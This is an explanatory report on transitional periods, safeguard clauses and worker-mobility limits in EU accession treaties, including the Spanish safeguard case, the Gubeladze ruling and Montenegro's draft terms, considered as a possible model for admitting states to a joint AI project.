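# Transitional periods and safeguard clauses in EU accession treaties, and whether they offer a model for a joint AI project

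## How does a country join the EU, and which rights can its accession treaty hold back?

An accession treaty is the agreement by which a country joins the European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 states with a common market, body of law and court. In principle, a new member takes on all of that law, the *acquis*, and gets the same rights as every other member on the day it enters, but every accession treaty has postponed part of this. The treaties behind the enlargements of 2004, 2007 and 2013 also gave the EU new powers to act against a new member that broke its commitments after entry, because existing members doubted that some newcomers were ready.

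In a joint AI project of the kind proposed, several states would develop the most capable AI systems together under shared control. The members would have to decide what to do about states that wanted to join later. One option is to grant newcomers rights in stages, which might allow the members to admit states they do not yet fully trust. The EU has admitted 22 countries in seven rounds since 1973 and wrote down the terms each time, so it has a long record to learn from.

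### From application to entry

Article 49 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2016) sets out how a country joins the EU. Any European state that respects the EU's values, including democracy and the rule of law, may apply. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must approve the application unanimously after consulting the Commission (the EU's executive) and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. The member states and the applicant then set the conditions of entry in an agreement, which all of them must ratify. The EU itself is not a party to the agreement, as Łazowski pointed out in *European Union Do Not Worry, Croatia Is Behind You* (2012).

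According to the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*, governments decide unanimously whether to make an applicant a candidate, whether to open negotiations, whether to open each chapter or cluster of chapters (the acquis has more than 30 chapters), and whether to close it provisionally. The Commission screens the applicant's laws chapter by chapter and reports to the governments. For most chapters, the EU also sets benchmarks that the applicant must meet before the chapter can close, according to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*. The Commission gives an opinion on whether the country is ready just before the governments' final decision, according to the European Commission's *EU accession process* (2020).

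An applicant can negotiate when parts of EU law start to apply, but not the content of that law. Tezcan (2015), in *Legal constraints on EU Member States as primary law makers*, notes that the long talks happen in areas where an applicant thinks it needs more time. The other areas mostly involve technical work.

After signing, the country may speak but not vote in EU bodies while it waits for the other signatories to ratify. The Jacques Delors Institute's *The accession treaty to the European Union* (2026) puts the average gap between signature and entry at 413 days, and the longest, for Bulgaria and Romania, at 616. One failed ratification blocks entry. Norway signed in 1972 and again in 1994 but never joined, because its voters rejected membership both times. Croatia's treaty set 1 July 2013 as the entry date, but by November 2012 only half the member states had ratified it, and Łazowski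 observed that the treaty had no fallback if one of them missed the deadline.

### Why the Court cannot strike the terms down

An accession treaty itself is short. The one that ten countries signed in Athens in 2003 has three articles. The terms are in the attached Act of Accession, which runs to about 4,800 pages with its annexes and protocols, according to Van Elsuwege's *The Treaty of Accession and Differentiation in the EU* (2005).

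An Act of Accession is primary law, which means it has the same rank as the EU's founding treaties and stands above ordinary EU legislation. It can therefore hold back rights that an ordinary EU regulation cannot. If a regulation barred one nationality from working across borders, for example, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could annul it for conflicting with the founding treaties.

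The leading case is LAISA v Council, *Judgment of the Court 28 April 1988* (1988), in which the applicants asked the European Court of Justice to annul provisions of an accession act and award damages. The Court held that it could not review the provisions because they recorded the results of the accession negotiations, a single package meant to resolve the difficulties that entry created for both sides.

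The Court can, however, review measures that the institutions take on the basis of an Act. In June 2004, for example, the Council used a procedure in the 2003 Act meant for technical adaptations to give Estonia extra time to apply EU rules on the electricity market. The Court ruled that the Council could not do this. Such a delay involves a political judgment, and the Act had a separate procedure for it, which required unanimity and had closed before Estonia joined.

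The Court also decides what an Act means, and it reads exceptions narrowly. In a case from 1978, the United Kingdom, a member since 1973, was still restricting potato imports after its general transitional period had ended. It relied on a clause that let new members keep their national arrangements for a product until the EU set up a common one. The Court admitted that the wording, taken alone, might support the British reading. But it rejected that reading because it would have given new members a privilege of indefinite length, and the Court said old members could accept such an inequality only temporarily.

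Tezcan concludes that this judgment rules out any permanent exception in an area essential to the internal market, such as the permanent safeguard clause on free movement of persons that the EU suggested in its negotiating framework for Turkey. That conclusion may be too strong, because the British clause was ambiguous. If a treaty explicitly made an inequality permanent, the Court would have much less room for interpretation, and after LAISA it could not annul the text.

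Article 49 allows only the "adjustments" to the founding treaties that an admission entails. Tezcan takes this to mean technical changes, such as adding seats and votes for the new member. On this reading, changes to how the Union works would need the separate revision procedure in Article 48. In 1978 the Commission was willing to accept broader changes, as long as enlargement caused them and they left the treaties' fundamental principles alone. The dispute has become less academic now that governments are drafting a treaty for Montenegro and the Jacques Delors Institute lists temporary restrictions on voting in the Council among the ideas for new treaties.

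Existing members have to write any restrictions on a new member's rights into the accession treaty before they sign it, because adding them later is close to impossible. Under Article 7 of the *Act concerning the conditions of accession of the Republic of Croatia* (also on EUR-Lex), the Act can be suspended or amended only through the procedure for revising the founding treaties, unless the Act itself provides otherwise. Every member, including Croatia, must ratify such a revision.

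### Four devices

The simplest device is the transitional period, which delays a rule until a date fixed in the treaty. The rule then applies without any further decision. Lithuania, for instance, did not have to apply the EU's limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides to large combustion plants in three cities until the end of 2015.

Schengen, the area whose members have dropped checks at the borders between them, works differently. Croatia's Act of Accession made all the Schengen rules binding from the first day, but some, including those that lift border checks, would apply only after evaluations had shown that Croatia met the conditions and the Council had then approved the step. That decision needed the agreement of every government already in Schengen. Adopting the euro also requires a separate decision after accession, based on economic tests.

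Tezcan calls these arrangements "quasi-transitional" because they have no end date. A country that never qualifies for Schengen or the euro stays outside it, and one that doesn't want to qualify can end up with a de facto opt-out, as Sweden, an old member, has with the euro. Tezcan still thinks the arrangements respect the equality of members, since the old members had to pass the same tests (Greece adopted the euro in 2001, two years after its launch). However, some old members had negotiated formal opt-outs from Schengen or the euro, which the new members could not do.

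A safeguard clause has no effect until a problem arises. Greece joined in January 1981, and that October the Commission used the clause in the Greek treaty to let France impose a quota on Greek cotton yarn. Seven Greek companies sued. The Court annulled part of the decision because the Commission had failed to consider contracts the companies had already signed in good faith.

Monitoring, the last of the four, does not hold back any rights by itself. After Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, the Commission kept monitoring their progress on judicial reform and corruption, and in Bulgaria on organised crime, under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). Each government had to report every March on its progress against a list of benchmarks, and the Commission could still invoke a safeguard clause if progress fell short. The Commission monitored Croatia before it joined, assessing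 it every six months between signature and entry.

Van Elsuwege found transitional arrangements in 15 of the 31 chapters of the 2003 negotiations, and the vast majority gave new members more time rather than protecting old members. The main exception was the free movement of workers, which old members could restrict for up to seven years. Under certain conditions, they could also keep out branches of Lithuanian banks until the end of 2007.

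The controls that remain after a country joins mainly protect existing members. Both old and new members can use the traditional safeguard clause, which covers economic trouble, but the 2003 treaty added two more that can be used only against new members. Monitoring also mainly reassures existing members. The Jacques Delors Institute describes a kind of trade in which joining countries ask for delays so that they can join quickly, and accept limits on their workers in return.

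### Why leverage falls after entry

The EU also has ordinary tools that it can use against any member, old or new, the most common being the infringement proceeding. The Commission writes to a government that it believes has broken EU law and, if the reply is unsatisfactory, can take the government to the Court, which can eventually impose fines. Van Elsuwege stresses that the Commission can start an infringement case only after a breach, whereas an imminent risk is enough to trigger the newer safeguard clauses. Some observers regard it as discriminatory that a new member that neglects its obligations faces both procedures, while an old member faces only infringement proceedings.

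Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council can suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote, for breaching the EU's basic values. The Council needs only a qualified majority to do this. But the heads of state or government, excluding the country concerned, must first agree unanimously that there is a serious and persistent breach, so one friendly government can block the suspension.

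Money is easier to withhold. Since 2021 the Council has been able to vote by qualified majority to suspend payments where failures in the rule of law put the EU budget at risk, and in December 2022 it held back about €6.3 billion from Hungary. This power did not exist when the 2004, 2007 and 2013 entrants joined.

Before entry, a candidate needs every government's approval at every stage, and a single unhappy member can hold it up for years without losing much itself. After entry, the country has a vote in the Council and a veto wherever the rules require unanimity. Apart from the second gates and the last of its transitional periods, it has little left to wait for. The EU has no procedure for expelling it. To enforce the rules, the EU must take away something the country already has, and the heaviest sanction requires the agreement of every other government.

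Before a country joins the EU, its progress towards membership depends on reforms, a practice called pre-accession conditionality. Tezcan describes the two newer safeguard clauses as a spillover of this practice into the period after entry, which seems right. They were an attempt to preserve some of the EU's bargaining power once a country had joined, and the EU could invoke them for three years after entry.

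Most of the evidence on how well this worked comes from the three enlargements below. In studies of them, "EU-15" usually means the 15 members before May 2004, "EU-8" means the eight central and eastern European states that joined that month, and "EU-2" means Bulgaria and Romania.

| Enlargement | Treaty signed | Entry | New members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 16 April 2003 | 1 May 2004 | Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia (the EU-8); Cyprus, Malta |
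| 2007 | 25 April 2005 | 1 January 2007 | Bulgaria, Romania (the EU-2) |
| 2013 | 9 December 2011 | 1 July 2013 | Croatia |

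## How did the limits on workers from new member states operate?

EU citizens can normally take a job in any member state without a work permit. The treaties for the 2004, 2007 and 2013 enlargements let existing members deny this right to workers from most of the new members for up to seven years. Each existing member decided for itself whether to do so and for how long. In 2005, for example, a Polish welder needed a work permit in Germany but not in Sweden.

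In March 2001, while the first of these treaties was still under negotiation, the Commission set out five options: full free movement from the day of entry, safeguard clauses, fixed quotas, a flexible transitional system, and a complete suspension for a fixed time. The governments chose the flexible system and added a safeguard clause.

### Two years, then three, then two

EU officials call the scheme "2+3+2" because its phases lasted two, three and two years. In the first phase, workers from the new members could take a job in an old member state only if that state's national law allowed it. Even old members that let everyone in did so under their own law. The Act of Accession suspended six articles of one EU regulation, those on eligibility for employment, and left the other rules on workers in force. Before the first two years ended, the Commission had to report on how the arrangements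 were working and the Council had to review them, but each government chose what to do next.

An old member state that wanted to keep its limits for three more years had to notify the European Commission in time. If it did not, free movement applied. According to the *Commission report on transitional arrangements regarding free movement of workers from Croatia*, notification was the only condition, and no EU institution could review the decision.

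After five years the restrictions were supposed to end. An old member could keep them for two more years only if its labour market faced serious disturbances or the threat of them, and it again had to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements on Free Movement of Workers* (2011) accepted that each government would identify such a disturbance for itself and that its notification would take effect without the Commission's approval. The government that wanted the restrictions was therefore the first to judge whether it met the condition, but the Commission still expected a full justification, with data, that went beyond citing the unemployment rate.

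| New members | End of first phase | End of second phase | Final end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-8 | 30 April 2006 | 30 April 2009 | 30 April 2011 |
| EU-2 | 31 December 2008 | 31 December 2011 | 31 December 2013 |
| Croatia | 30 June 2015 | 30 June 2018 | 30 June 2020 |

Each new member could request one further review. All of the EU-8 did so in September 2008, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in June 2011. These requests put the restrictions back on the Council's agenda, but the old members still decided whether to keep them.

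Cyprus and Malta also joined in 2004, but existing member states could not restrict workers from either country, apparently because both were so small. Lloyd-Jones and Sales (2019), in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Gubeladze*, describe the purpose of the UK's worker registration scheme as protecting labour markets from large numbers of workers from the eight most populous new members. Cypriots were quite willing to move, but there were few of them. The European Commission's *The impact of free movement of workers in the context of EU* (2008) reports that the number who had moved to another member state in the previous four years equalled 3% of Cyprus's working-age population, a rate that only Lithuania exceeded.

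### What old members could not restrict

The restrictions covered only access to employment. Citizens of the new members could travel to any old member, live there and work for themselves. A Romanian plumber needed permission to take a job with a British firm, but could set up a business in Britain without it. Some governments acknowledged early on that this difference might be encouraging people to declare themselves self-employed, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements* (2006).

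Once a worker had legally obtained a job, the employer and the state had to treat them like a national in pay, working conditions, tax and social benefits. The EU's rules for coordinating social security between countries also applied from the first day.

Once an old member had admitted a worker to its labour market for an uninterrupted 12 months, the worker gained free access to that market, but not to any other. Shorter periods did not count, so someone could pick fruit in Germany for three months every summer for years without acquiring this right. Workers who had acquired it lost it if they left the labour market voluntarily.

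Two other rules limited the national measures. Under the standstill rule, an old member could not make access to its labour market more difficult than it had been when the governments signed the treaty. When admitting workers, old members also had to prefer those from the new members to those from outside the EU.

A worker's spouse or child under 21 could usually take a job at once if they were living legally with the worker on the day of accession and the worker had been admitted for at least 12 months. Family members who arrived later had to wait.

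### Posted workers and reciprocity

A firm can also send its own employees abroad for a limited time to carry out a contract. EU law treats the posting of these workers as part of the firm's freedom to provide services, which the limits on workers generally did not cover. A Polish building firm could therefore have brought Polish builders to Berlin even while Germany required permits for Poles who applied for jobs there.

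Germany and Austria, which both border several of the EU-8, obtained an extra right to limit the posting of workers in sensitive sectors such as construction. They could use this right only while they also restricted ordinary workers.

Other old members had no such right, but the Court of Justice gave them part of it in February 2011. The case, *Vicoplus*, concerned businesses that the Dutch authorities had fined for posting Polish workers to the Netherlands without work permits. The Court ruled that a firm whose business is hiring out labour gives its employees access to the host country's labour market. The Netherlands and any other old member with restrictions in force could therefore require permits for such workers under the transitional rules.

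New members could impose equivalent restrictions on workers from countries that restricted theirs. Poland, Slovenia and Hungary did this after 2004. Slovenia stopped in May 2006 and Poland in January 2007, while Hungary was still doing it in late 2008, though by then skilled workers did not need a permit. Bulgaria and Romania never retaliated. Croatia restricted workers from all 13 countries that restricted Croatians. The right to retaliate probably did little to deter restrictions, because few people from western Europe were looking for work in the new members.

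### What the governments chose

Only Sweden, Ireland and the United Kingdom opened their labour markets to the EU-8 in May 2004. The other 12 old members still required work permits, some with quotas. Greece, Spain, Portugal and Finland opened on the first day of the second phase, and Italy followed that July. The Netherlands, Luxembourg and France opened later in that phase, which they were free to do at any time. By November 2008 only Belgium, Denmark, Germany and Austria still had restrictions, and Germany and Austria kept theirs until the final deadline in 2011.

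Governments were more cautious in 2007. Of the EU-15, only Sweden and Finland let Bulgarians and Romanians work freely at once. Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had immediately opened their labour markets to workers from the new member states in 2004, imposed restrictions.

| Old member | EU-8 workers | Bulgarian and Romanian workers | Croatian workers in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Free access from May 2004 | Free access from January 2007 | Free access |
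| Ireland | Free access from May 2004 | Restrictions, still in force in November 2011 | Free access |
| United Kingdom | Free access from May 2004, with compulsory registration | Restrictions, still in force in November 2011 | Restrictions |
| Germany | Work permits, with easier terms for some engineers; limits on posting | Restrictions with some exemptions, still in force in November 2011; limits on posting | Restrictions |
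| Austria | Work permits, with simpler procedures for 65 professions; limits on posting | Restrictions with some exemptions, still in force in November 2011; limits on posting | Restrictions |

"Restrictions" covers a wide range. Denmark, for instance, did not require a permit from EU-8 workers if a collective agreement covered the job.

New members also had to decide whether to restrict workers from countries that joined after them. Of the ten countries that joined in 2004, all except Hungary and Malta opened their labour markets to Bulgarians and Romanians immediately. When Croatia joined, the 13 countries that restricted its workers included Slovenia, whose own workers had been subject to the scheme until 2011, and Cyprus and Malta, whose workers had been exempt from it.

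### Spain closes its labour market again

An old member that had opened its labour market could close it again under a safeguard clause in the rules on workers. To use the clause, it had to be suffering or expecting a disturbance that could seriously threaten living standards or employment in a particular region or occupation. Normally it had to ask the Commission to suspend free movement, and the Commission had two weeks to decide. In urgent and exceptional cases, it could suspend free movement itself and give its reasons afterwards.

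Spain had given Romanians free access to its labour market since 1 January 2009. On 22 July 2011 it used the urgent procedure to reintroduce restrictions. The government argued that the summer farming season would draw in more Romanians while Spain waited for the Commission's answer. On 28 July it asked the Commission to approve suspending free access nationwide and in every sector. The Commission agreed on 11 August, the last day of the two weeks it had to decide.

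The *Commission Decision of 11 August 2011* cites Spanish unemployment of 21.0% in June 2011, the highest in the EU, against an average of 9.4%. Youth unemployment was 45.7%. Employment had fallen by 9% between 2008 and 2010, and by a third in construction. The number of Romanians living in Spain had grown from 388,000 at the start of 2006 to 823,000 four years later, and more than 30% of them were unemployed.

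These figures show that the Spanish labour market was in serious trouble. There was much less evidence that new Romanian arrivals were making it worse. The Commission wrote only that continued inflows would probably add to the pressure, and it acknowledged that inflows had already fallen somewhat. It also allowed restrictions throughout Spain under a clause written for particular regions and occupations. It reasoned that the slump had reached all of them, and that partial restrictions might push workers from one region or sector into another.

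The Commission attached conditions to its decision. Romanians who already had a job in Spain, or had registered there as jobseekers, kept their rights, as did their families. Spain had to send labour market data every quarter, and the Commission could narrow or end the restrictions early if circumstances changed. Any member state could also ask the Council to amend or annul the decision, as Eurasia Review's *EU Accepts That Spain Can Temporarily Restrict Free Movement Of Romanian Workers* notes. Bulgarians, who had come under the same transitional rules, kept free access to Spanish jobs throughout.

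Spain had opened its labour market to Romanian workers early, but it later had permission to restrict them until the end of 2012. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2012* (2012) extended that permission to 31 December 2013, the last day of the seven years in which member states could restrict Romanian workers.

### The Worker Registration Scheme and the Gubeladze case

The United Kingdom let EU-8 nationals take any job from May 2004, but until they had worked for 12 months, they had to register with its Worker Registration Scheme before starting each job and pay £90 each time. Unregistered work gave them no right to reside in the country, and without that right they could not claim some benefits. The government wanted to monitor how many people came and to protect the benefits system from people who did not intend to work.

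In 2008 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered the scheme in *Zalewska*. All the judges agreed that the scheme had to be proportionate, which in EU law means that it must be suitable and necessary for its aim and must not impose an excessive burden. A bare majority found that it met this test.

The second phase ended the following year, during the financial crisis. The government asked its expert advisers, the Migration Advisory Committee, whether to keep the scheme for the last two years. The committee found that the recession had caused a serious disturbance of the labour market. It thought ending the scheme was very unlikely to change the number of arrivals substantially, although the fee might be deterring a few people. Since even a small increase in arrivals could do some harm in a recession, it recommended keeping the scheme, and the government extended it to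 30 April 2011.

Tamara Gubeladze, a Latvian, came to the United Kingdom in 2008 and worked for several employers between September 2009 and November 2012, but she obtained her registration certificate only in August 2010. When she claimed state pension credit, a means-tested benefit, in October 2012, the government refused because she needed three years of continuous legal residence and, in its view, the period before she registered did not count. She challenged the extension of the registration scheme as disproportionate and won in the Upper Tribunal and the Court of Appeal. The government then appealed to the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court.

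In that case, the government argued that proportionality did not apply. It said that EU-8 nationals had never had full free movement rights, so a transitional measure could not interfere with them, and that it only had to stay within the terms of the Act of Accession and notify the Commission. Lloyd-Jones and Sales rejected this, and the other five judges agreed. Latvians had become EU citizens on 1 May 2004, and the Act described the national measures as a "derogation", meaning an exception to rights that Latvians would otherwise enjoy. The derogation was meant to protect labour markets for a time, but it did not give governments unlimited freedom in how they did so.

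The government then had to defend the extension itself. It had introduced the scheme to monitor arrivals and protect the benefits system, but in the third phase it could keep restrictions only to deal with a disturbance of the labour market. Its lawyer accepted that protecting the benefits system was no longer a valid aim. The government could then rely only on the small deterrent effect that the committee had identified. Nobody had asked the committee whether that effect justified the burden on workers and employers, and the government produced no evidence that it had weighed the two itself.

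The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal on 19 June 2019, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) reports. Garden Court North Chambers' *Unanimous Supreme Court decides Worker Registration Scheme unlawful after 2009* (2019), published by the barristers' chambers that acted for Gubeladze, says the result exposed unlawful treatment of EU nationals on a large scale. The ruling also affected other claims. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v KK (JSA)*, a jobseeker had applied for benefits in March 2009 and had no decision by 1 May. Ward (2019), the judge, held in October 2019 that the authorities had to decide the claim on the basis that the scheme no longer had legal effect.

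National courts can therefore review how a government uses a transitional period, even though the Court of Justice will not review the accession terms themselves. But the ruling came eight years after the scheme closed. It could help people with an unresolved benefit claim, but not people the fee had deterred from coming in 2009.

### Up to nine years for Montenegro

Negotiators provisionally closed Montenegro's chapter on workers on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Montenegro*. The European Union (2026) had set out its terms three days earlier in a common position with draft treaty text. The document describes the time limits as similar to those of the earlier enlargements, but the phases in the draft last four, three and two years. Existing members could restrict Montenegrin workers for up to nine years. They would not have to show a disturbance of their labour market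 for the first seven, compared with the first five under the earlier treaties.

The draft is more liberal than the 2003 treaty in one respect. The 2003 treaty applied national rules automatically in the first phase. Under the draft, an existing member state that wants to restrict Montenegrin workers would have to notify the Commission before Montenegro joins. Otherwise, free movement would apply from the first day.

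The safeguard clause would be easier to invoke than the one Spain used. At any time during the nine years, an old member could cite a serious threat to public services such as housing, healthcare or social security, as well as to living standards or employment.

The Netherlands would join Germany and Austria as a country that can limit workers posted from Montenegro. Its list of sectors includes farming, food, construction and logistics. The German list covers construction, industrial cleaning and interior decorating, and the Austrian one also includes security and home nursing. The German and Austrian lists still use a 1990 classification of industries, which suggests the drafters copied them from earlier treaties. If a sensitive sector suffered serious and persistent disturbances, other existing members that restrict Montenegrin workers could ask the Commission to let them limit posting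 too.

The 12-month rule, the standstill rule, the preference over workers from outside the EU and Montenegro's right to reciprocate all remain.

Montenegro would face the longest restrictions so far, which is odd because Cyprus and Malta seem to have been spared for their small populations, and Montenegro, with a little over 600,000 people, has fewer than Cyprus had in 2004. A likely explanation is that governments are thinking about the candidates behind it, such as Ukraine. In June 2026 Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg called for a general template for future accession treaties in a non-paper, an informal document for testing ideas. According to the news site European Western Balkans, the five want future treaties to limit workers and want to discuss whether to "enhance" those limits. The Montenegrin draft already enhances them by adding two years.

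These terms are not yet final. Under the negotiating rules, an agreement on one chapter becomes final only when the parties agree on all the chapters, and the EU has said it will return to the chapter on workers if necessary.

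## What effects did the limits on workers have?

Governments limited workers from the new members because they feared a large inflow would push down wages and put their own citizens out of work. About three million people moved, but economists have found only small effects on wages and employment in the countries that received them. The limits probably changed where people went more than how many left home, and Britain and Ireland took in some of the workers who would otherwise have gone to Germany.

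### How many people moved

Many of the figures come from the European Commission's reviews of 2006, 2008 and 2011. The Commission had a stake in the answer because its job includes defending free movement, and it argued against the limits in all three reviews. In 2006 it also urged governments to give their citizens an "overall positive message" about free movement. It also paid for two of the main outside studies, but the economists who wrote them disagreed with it about whether the limits had diverted workers.

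In its 2008 review, the European Commission estimated that the number of people from the ten countries that joined in 2004 living in the EU-15 had grown from just over 900,000 in 2003 to about 2 million in 2007. They made up around 5% of the working-age population in Ireland and 1.2% in the United Kingdom, but much less in most other EU-15 countries. Of the working-age Poles who had moved within the EU in the previous four years, 59% lived in the United Kingdom, 17% in Ireland and 11% in Germany. About half of the EU-8 citizens who had come to work in the United Kingdom since 2004 may have left by 2008.

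The European Commission counted 2.9 million Bulgarians and Romanians in other member states at the end of 2010, up from 1.4 million just before their countries joined. More than 70% of them lived in Italy or Spain. Their number had already grown by about 220,000 a year between 2003 and 2006, before they had any right to free movement.

All these figures are rough. *Labour mobility within the EU* (Fic, Holland and colleagues, 2011), one of the studies the Commission paid for, found that the EU's labour force survey typically counted 20 to 40% fewer migrants from the new members than the population statistics did. Some of the recorded growth also came from people who were already there but were counted only once they could work legally. Up to 40% of the workers who signed up to the British registration scheme in 2004 may have arrived before Britain opened its labour market.

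Fic and colleagues estimated that 1.8% of the EU-8 population moved to the EU-15 between 2004 and 2009, and that about a quarter of these migrants would have moved even without enlargement. For Bulgaria and Romania, they estimated that just under half would have moved anyway.

### Small effects on wages and jobs

The 2008 review estimated that the extra migration from the EU-8 had lowered wages in the EU-15 by 0.08% and raised unemployment by 0.04 percentage points. Both effects disappeared in the long run. In 2011 the Commission reported that migration from Bulgaria and Romania had lowered wages by 0.24% in the EU-15, or about €5 on a monthly wage of €2,000, and by about 0.7% in Spain and Italy. This wage effect did not fade with time, but the effect on unemployment was only 0.02 percentage points and disappeared.

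These estimates come from economic models that compare actual migration with less migration, so they do not directly measure what the limits achieved. Ireland's experience is a better guide to what Germany avoided by staying closed. Ireland opened at once and received far more workers for its size than any other old member. Fic and colleagues estimated that the inflow raised Irish unemployment slightly between 2005 and 2007 and lowered it somewhat by 2009.

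*Labour mobility within the EU in the context of enlargement* (Brücker, Baas and colleagues, 2009), the other study the Commission paid for, found that less-skilled workers lost slightly more than others. Foreign workers already living in the EU-15 lost the most, while native workers as a group gained slightly.

The effects were much larger in the countries people left. Fic and colleagues expected emigration to leave total output about 6% lower in Lithuania, 5% lower in Bulgaria and more than 10% lower in Romania. Because the population also shrank, output per person fell by much less, and in Poland it rose.

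### Did the limits reduce migration or redirect it?

The Commission maintained that the limits had little influence on where people went. In 2008 it pointed out that Sweden had opened its labour market but attracted few workers, while Germany and Austria had kept theirs restricted but attracted relatively many.

This comparison is weak because Germany borders Poland and had long been the main destination for Polish emigrants, so it would have attracted many Poles under almost any rules. Measuring the effect of the limits requires an estimate of how many more would have come if Germany had opened its labour market. Some of the early figures were also hard to compare. Germany issued about 500,000 work permits to people from the new members in 2004, nearly four times the number of applicants to the British registration scheme from May to December. But 95% of the German permits had time limits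 or other restrictions, and the Commission estimated that only about 100,000 people from the new members had longer-term jobs in Germany.

Britain and Ireland received 18% of the net inflow from the EU-8 before enlargement and 70% in the four years after it. Brücker and colleagues concluded that there had been a "substantial diversion" of migrants from Austria and Germany to those two countries. Migration to Germany still grew. Brenke, Yuksel and Zimmermann, in *EU Enlargement Under Continued Mobility Restrictions*, found that Germany's net inflow from the EU-8 was 2.5 times as large after enlargement as in the four years before.

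*Labor market laws and intra European migration* scored how open each western European country's labour market was to workers from the new members between 2004 and 2010. Migration to a country tended to rise when it relaxed its own rules and to fall when competing destinations relaxed theirs. This held after accounting for economic conditions, welfare spending and the number of migrants already there.

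Fic and colleagues also saw "clear evidence" that the limits diverted workers from Germany to Britain and Ireland, but they warned against exaggerating this effect, because economic and demographic changes often mattered more. Sweden, for example, opened its labour market on the same day as Britain and Ireland, but few workers came, perhaps because fewer of them spoke the language or had friends there.

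The evidence that the limits diverted Bulgarian and Romanian workers to other countries is weak. The biggest change in where they went was a shift from Spain to Italy, even though Spain dropped its restrictions in 2009 and Italy kept some. Fic and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in Spain's share of these workers to rising unemployment there.

Migration may stay diverted after the limits end, because migrants tend to go where they already know people. Fic and colleagues expected the redistribution of EU-8 workers to be permanent. They estimated that this would raise long-run output by at least 0.1% in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Sweden and lower it by at least 0.1% in Germany, Austria, Belgium and Denmark. If so, Germany and Austria slightly reduced their own long-run output by keeping workers out.

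It is harder to tell whether the limits also reduced the total number of people who left home. *Enlargement of the EU Eastwards*, a forecast by the German research institute DIW Berlin, estimated that using the full seven years would reduce the number in the long run by only a few thousand, because the income gap would not narrow much in that time. The short-run reduction was presumably larger, since some people who could not get a permit for Germany in 2005 would have stayed home rather than gone to Britain.

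### The British forecast

In 2003 the economist Christian Dustmann and four colleagues forecast migration from the EU-8 for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. They projected a net inflow to the United Kingdom of 5,000 people a year in one main scenario and 13,000 in the other, averaged over ten years. According to Hansard (2003), the minister Beverley Hughes cited the report that November when she told Parliament that the numbers would not be significant.

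The actual net inflow from 2004 to 2012 was 423,000, or about 50,000 a year, according to official statistics cited in *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement in 2004 are Misinterpreted* (Dustmann and Preston, 2014). The 2011 census suggests that even this may be too low. Jack Straw, who was Foreign Secretary in 2004, later called the predictions "completely catastrophic" and said they were wrong by a factor of ten.

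Dustmann and Preston, who both worked on the forecast, reply that critics ignored its main assumption, that Germany and other large members would open their labour markets at the same time. The report also forecast a net inflow to Germany of 20,000 to 210,000 people a year, and suggested that up to a third of them might go to the United Kingdom if Germany stayed closed. A full third would add 7,000 to 70,000 a year to the British figures, for a total of roughly 12,000 to 83,000, a range that includes the actual outcome.

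This defence is only partly convincing. A range that wide would fit almost any outcome, and Dustmann and Preston call the one-third figure speculative. Migration Watch UK, which campaigns for lower immigration, points out in *Full Fact On East European Migration Falls Well Short Of The Mark* that, according to the 2003 report's summary, migration to the United Kingdom was not likely to be overly large even in the worst case. That would have reassured a minister who read only the summary. Migration Watch UK had itself suggested 40,000 a year in *The impact on immigration of the EU expansion to Eastern Europe*. This was much closer to the actual outcome, although the group described it as a "back of the envelope calculation".

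Dustmann told the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs that he was "absolutely sure" fewer workers would have come to Britain if Germany had opened its labour market, according to the committee's *First Report*. But some of the forecasting error probably arose because the forecasters had so little data on migration from the EU-8 that they had to rely on past migration from other countries. We therefore can't tell from the error how many workers Germany's limits diverted.

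### What if everyone had opened earlier or later?

Old members opened their labour markets at different times, which economists can treat as a natural experiment. If migration from Poland to Spain jumped when Spain opened in 2006, but migration to Germany, which was still closed, did not, the difference would probably be due to the change in Spain's rules.

*Goods and Factor Market Integration* (Caliendo, Opromolla and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to estimate how much easier the openings made it to migrate. It took annual migration flows from the EU's labour force survey, which asks people where they lived a year earlier. In these data, Germany's share of Polish emigrants kept falling after enlargement, and by 2007 the United Kingdom's share was larger.

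The method works only if migration to the countries that opened and to those that stayed closed would otherwise have followed similar trends. Caliendo and colleagues found support for this in the trends before the openings. They also argue that governments chose their dates for political reasons that had little to do with how many migrants they could expect. That is doubtful for Germany and Austria, which had negotiated extra limits on posted workers and kept their restrictions until the last day allowed.

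The economists then put their estimates into a model of 17 EU countries. Each year, people in the model compare real wages and future prospects across countries and move if they expect to gain more than they lose by moving. Newcomers make a country more productive, because firms and workers benefit from being near each other, but they also make land and buildings scarcer. The countries trade with one another, which matters because the 2004 enlargement removed the remaining tariffs between old and new members as well as opening labour markets.

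To isolate the effect of enlargement, Caliendo and colleagues ran the model again with tariffs and migration rules kept as they were before 2004. Everything else, including technology and the other costs of moving and trading, changed as it actually had. By comparing the two runs, they estimate that enlargement had added about 1 million people from the new members to the population of the EU-15 by 2015.

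The table shows their estimates of the percentage change in welfare. A 1% gain is worth as much to a household as consuming 1% more.

| Group | Whole enlargement | Tariff cuts alone | Opening to migration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members, all | +1.17 | +0.35 | +0.79 |
| New members, low-skilled | +1.10 | +0.33 | +0.76 |
| New members, high-skilled | +1.70 | +0.55 | +1.08 |
| EU-15, all | +0.04 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
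| EU-15, low-skilled | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| EU-15, high-skilled | +0.14 | +0.15 | −0.01 |

New members gained far more than old ones, mainly from migration. Households in the EU-15 gained from cheaper goods and lost a little from migration. Low-skilled households in the United Kingdom were the only group in any country to lose overall, by 0.14%, because they faced the most new competition for jobs.

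The small gain for the EU-15 depends on the assumptions used. It became a loss of 0.08% when Caliendo and colleagues assumed that migrants also crowd public services such as schools and hospitals. Under the same assumption, the gain for new members rose to 1.44%.

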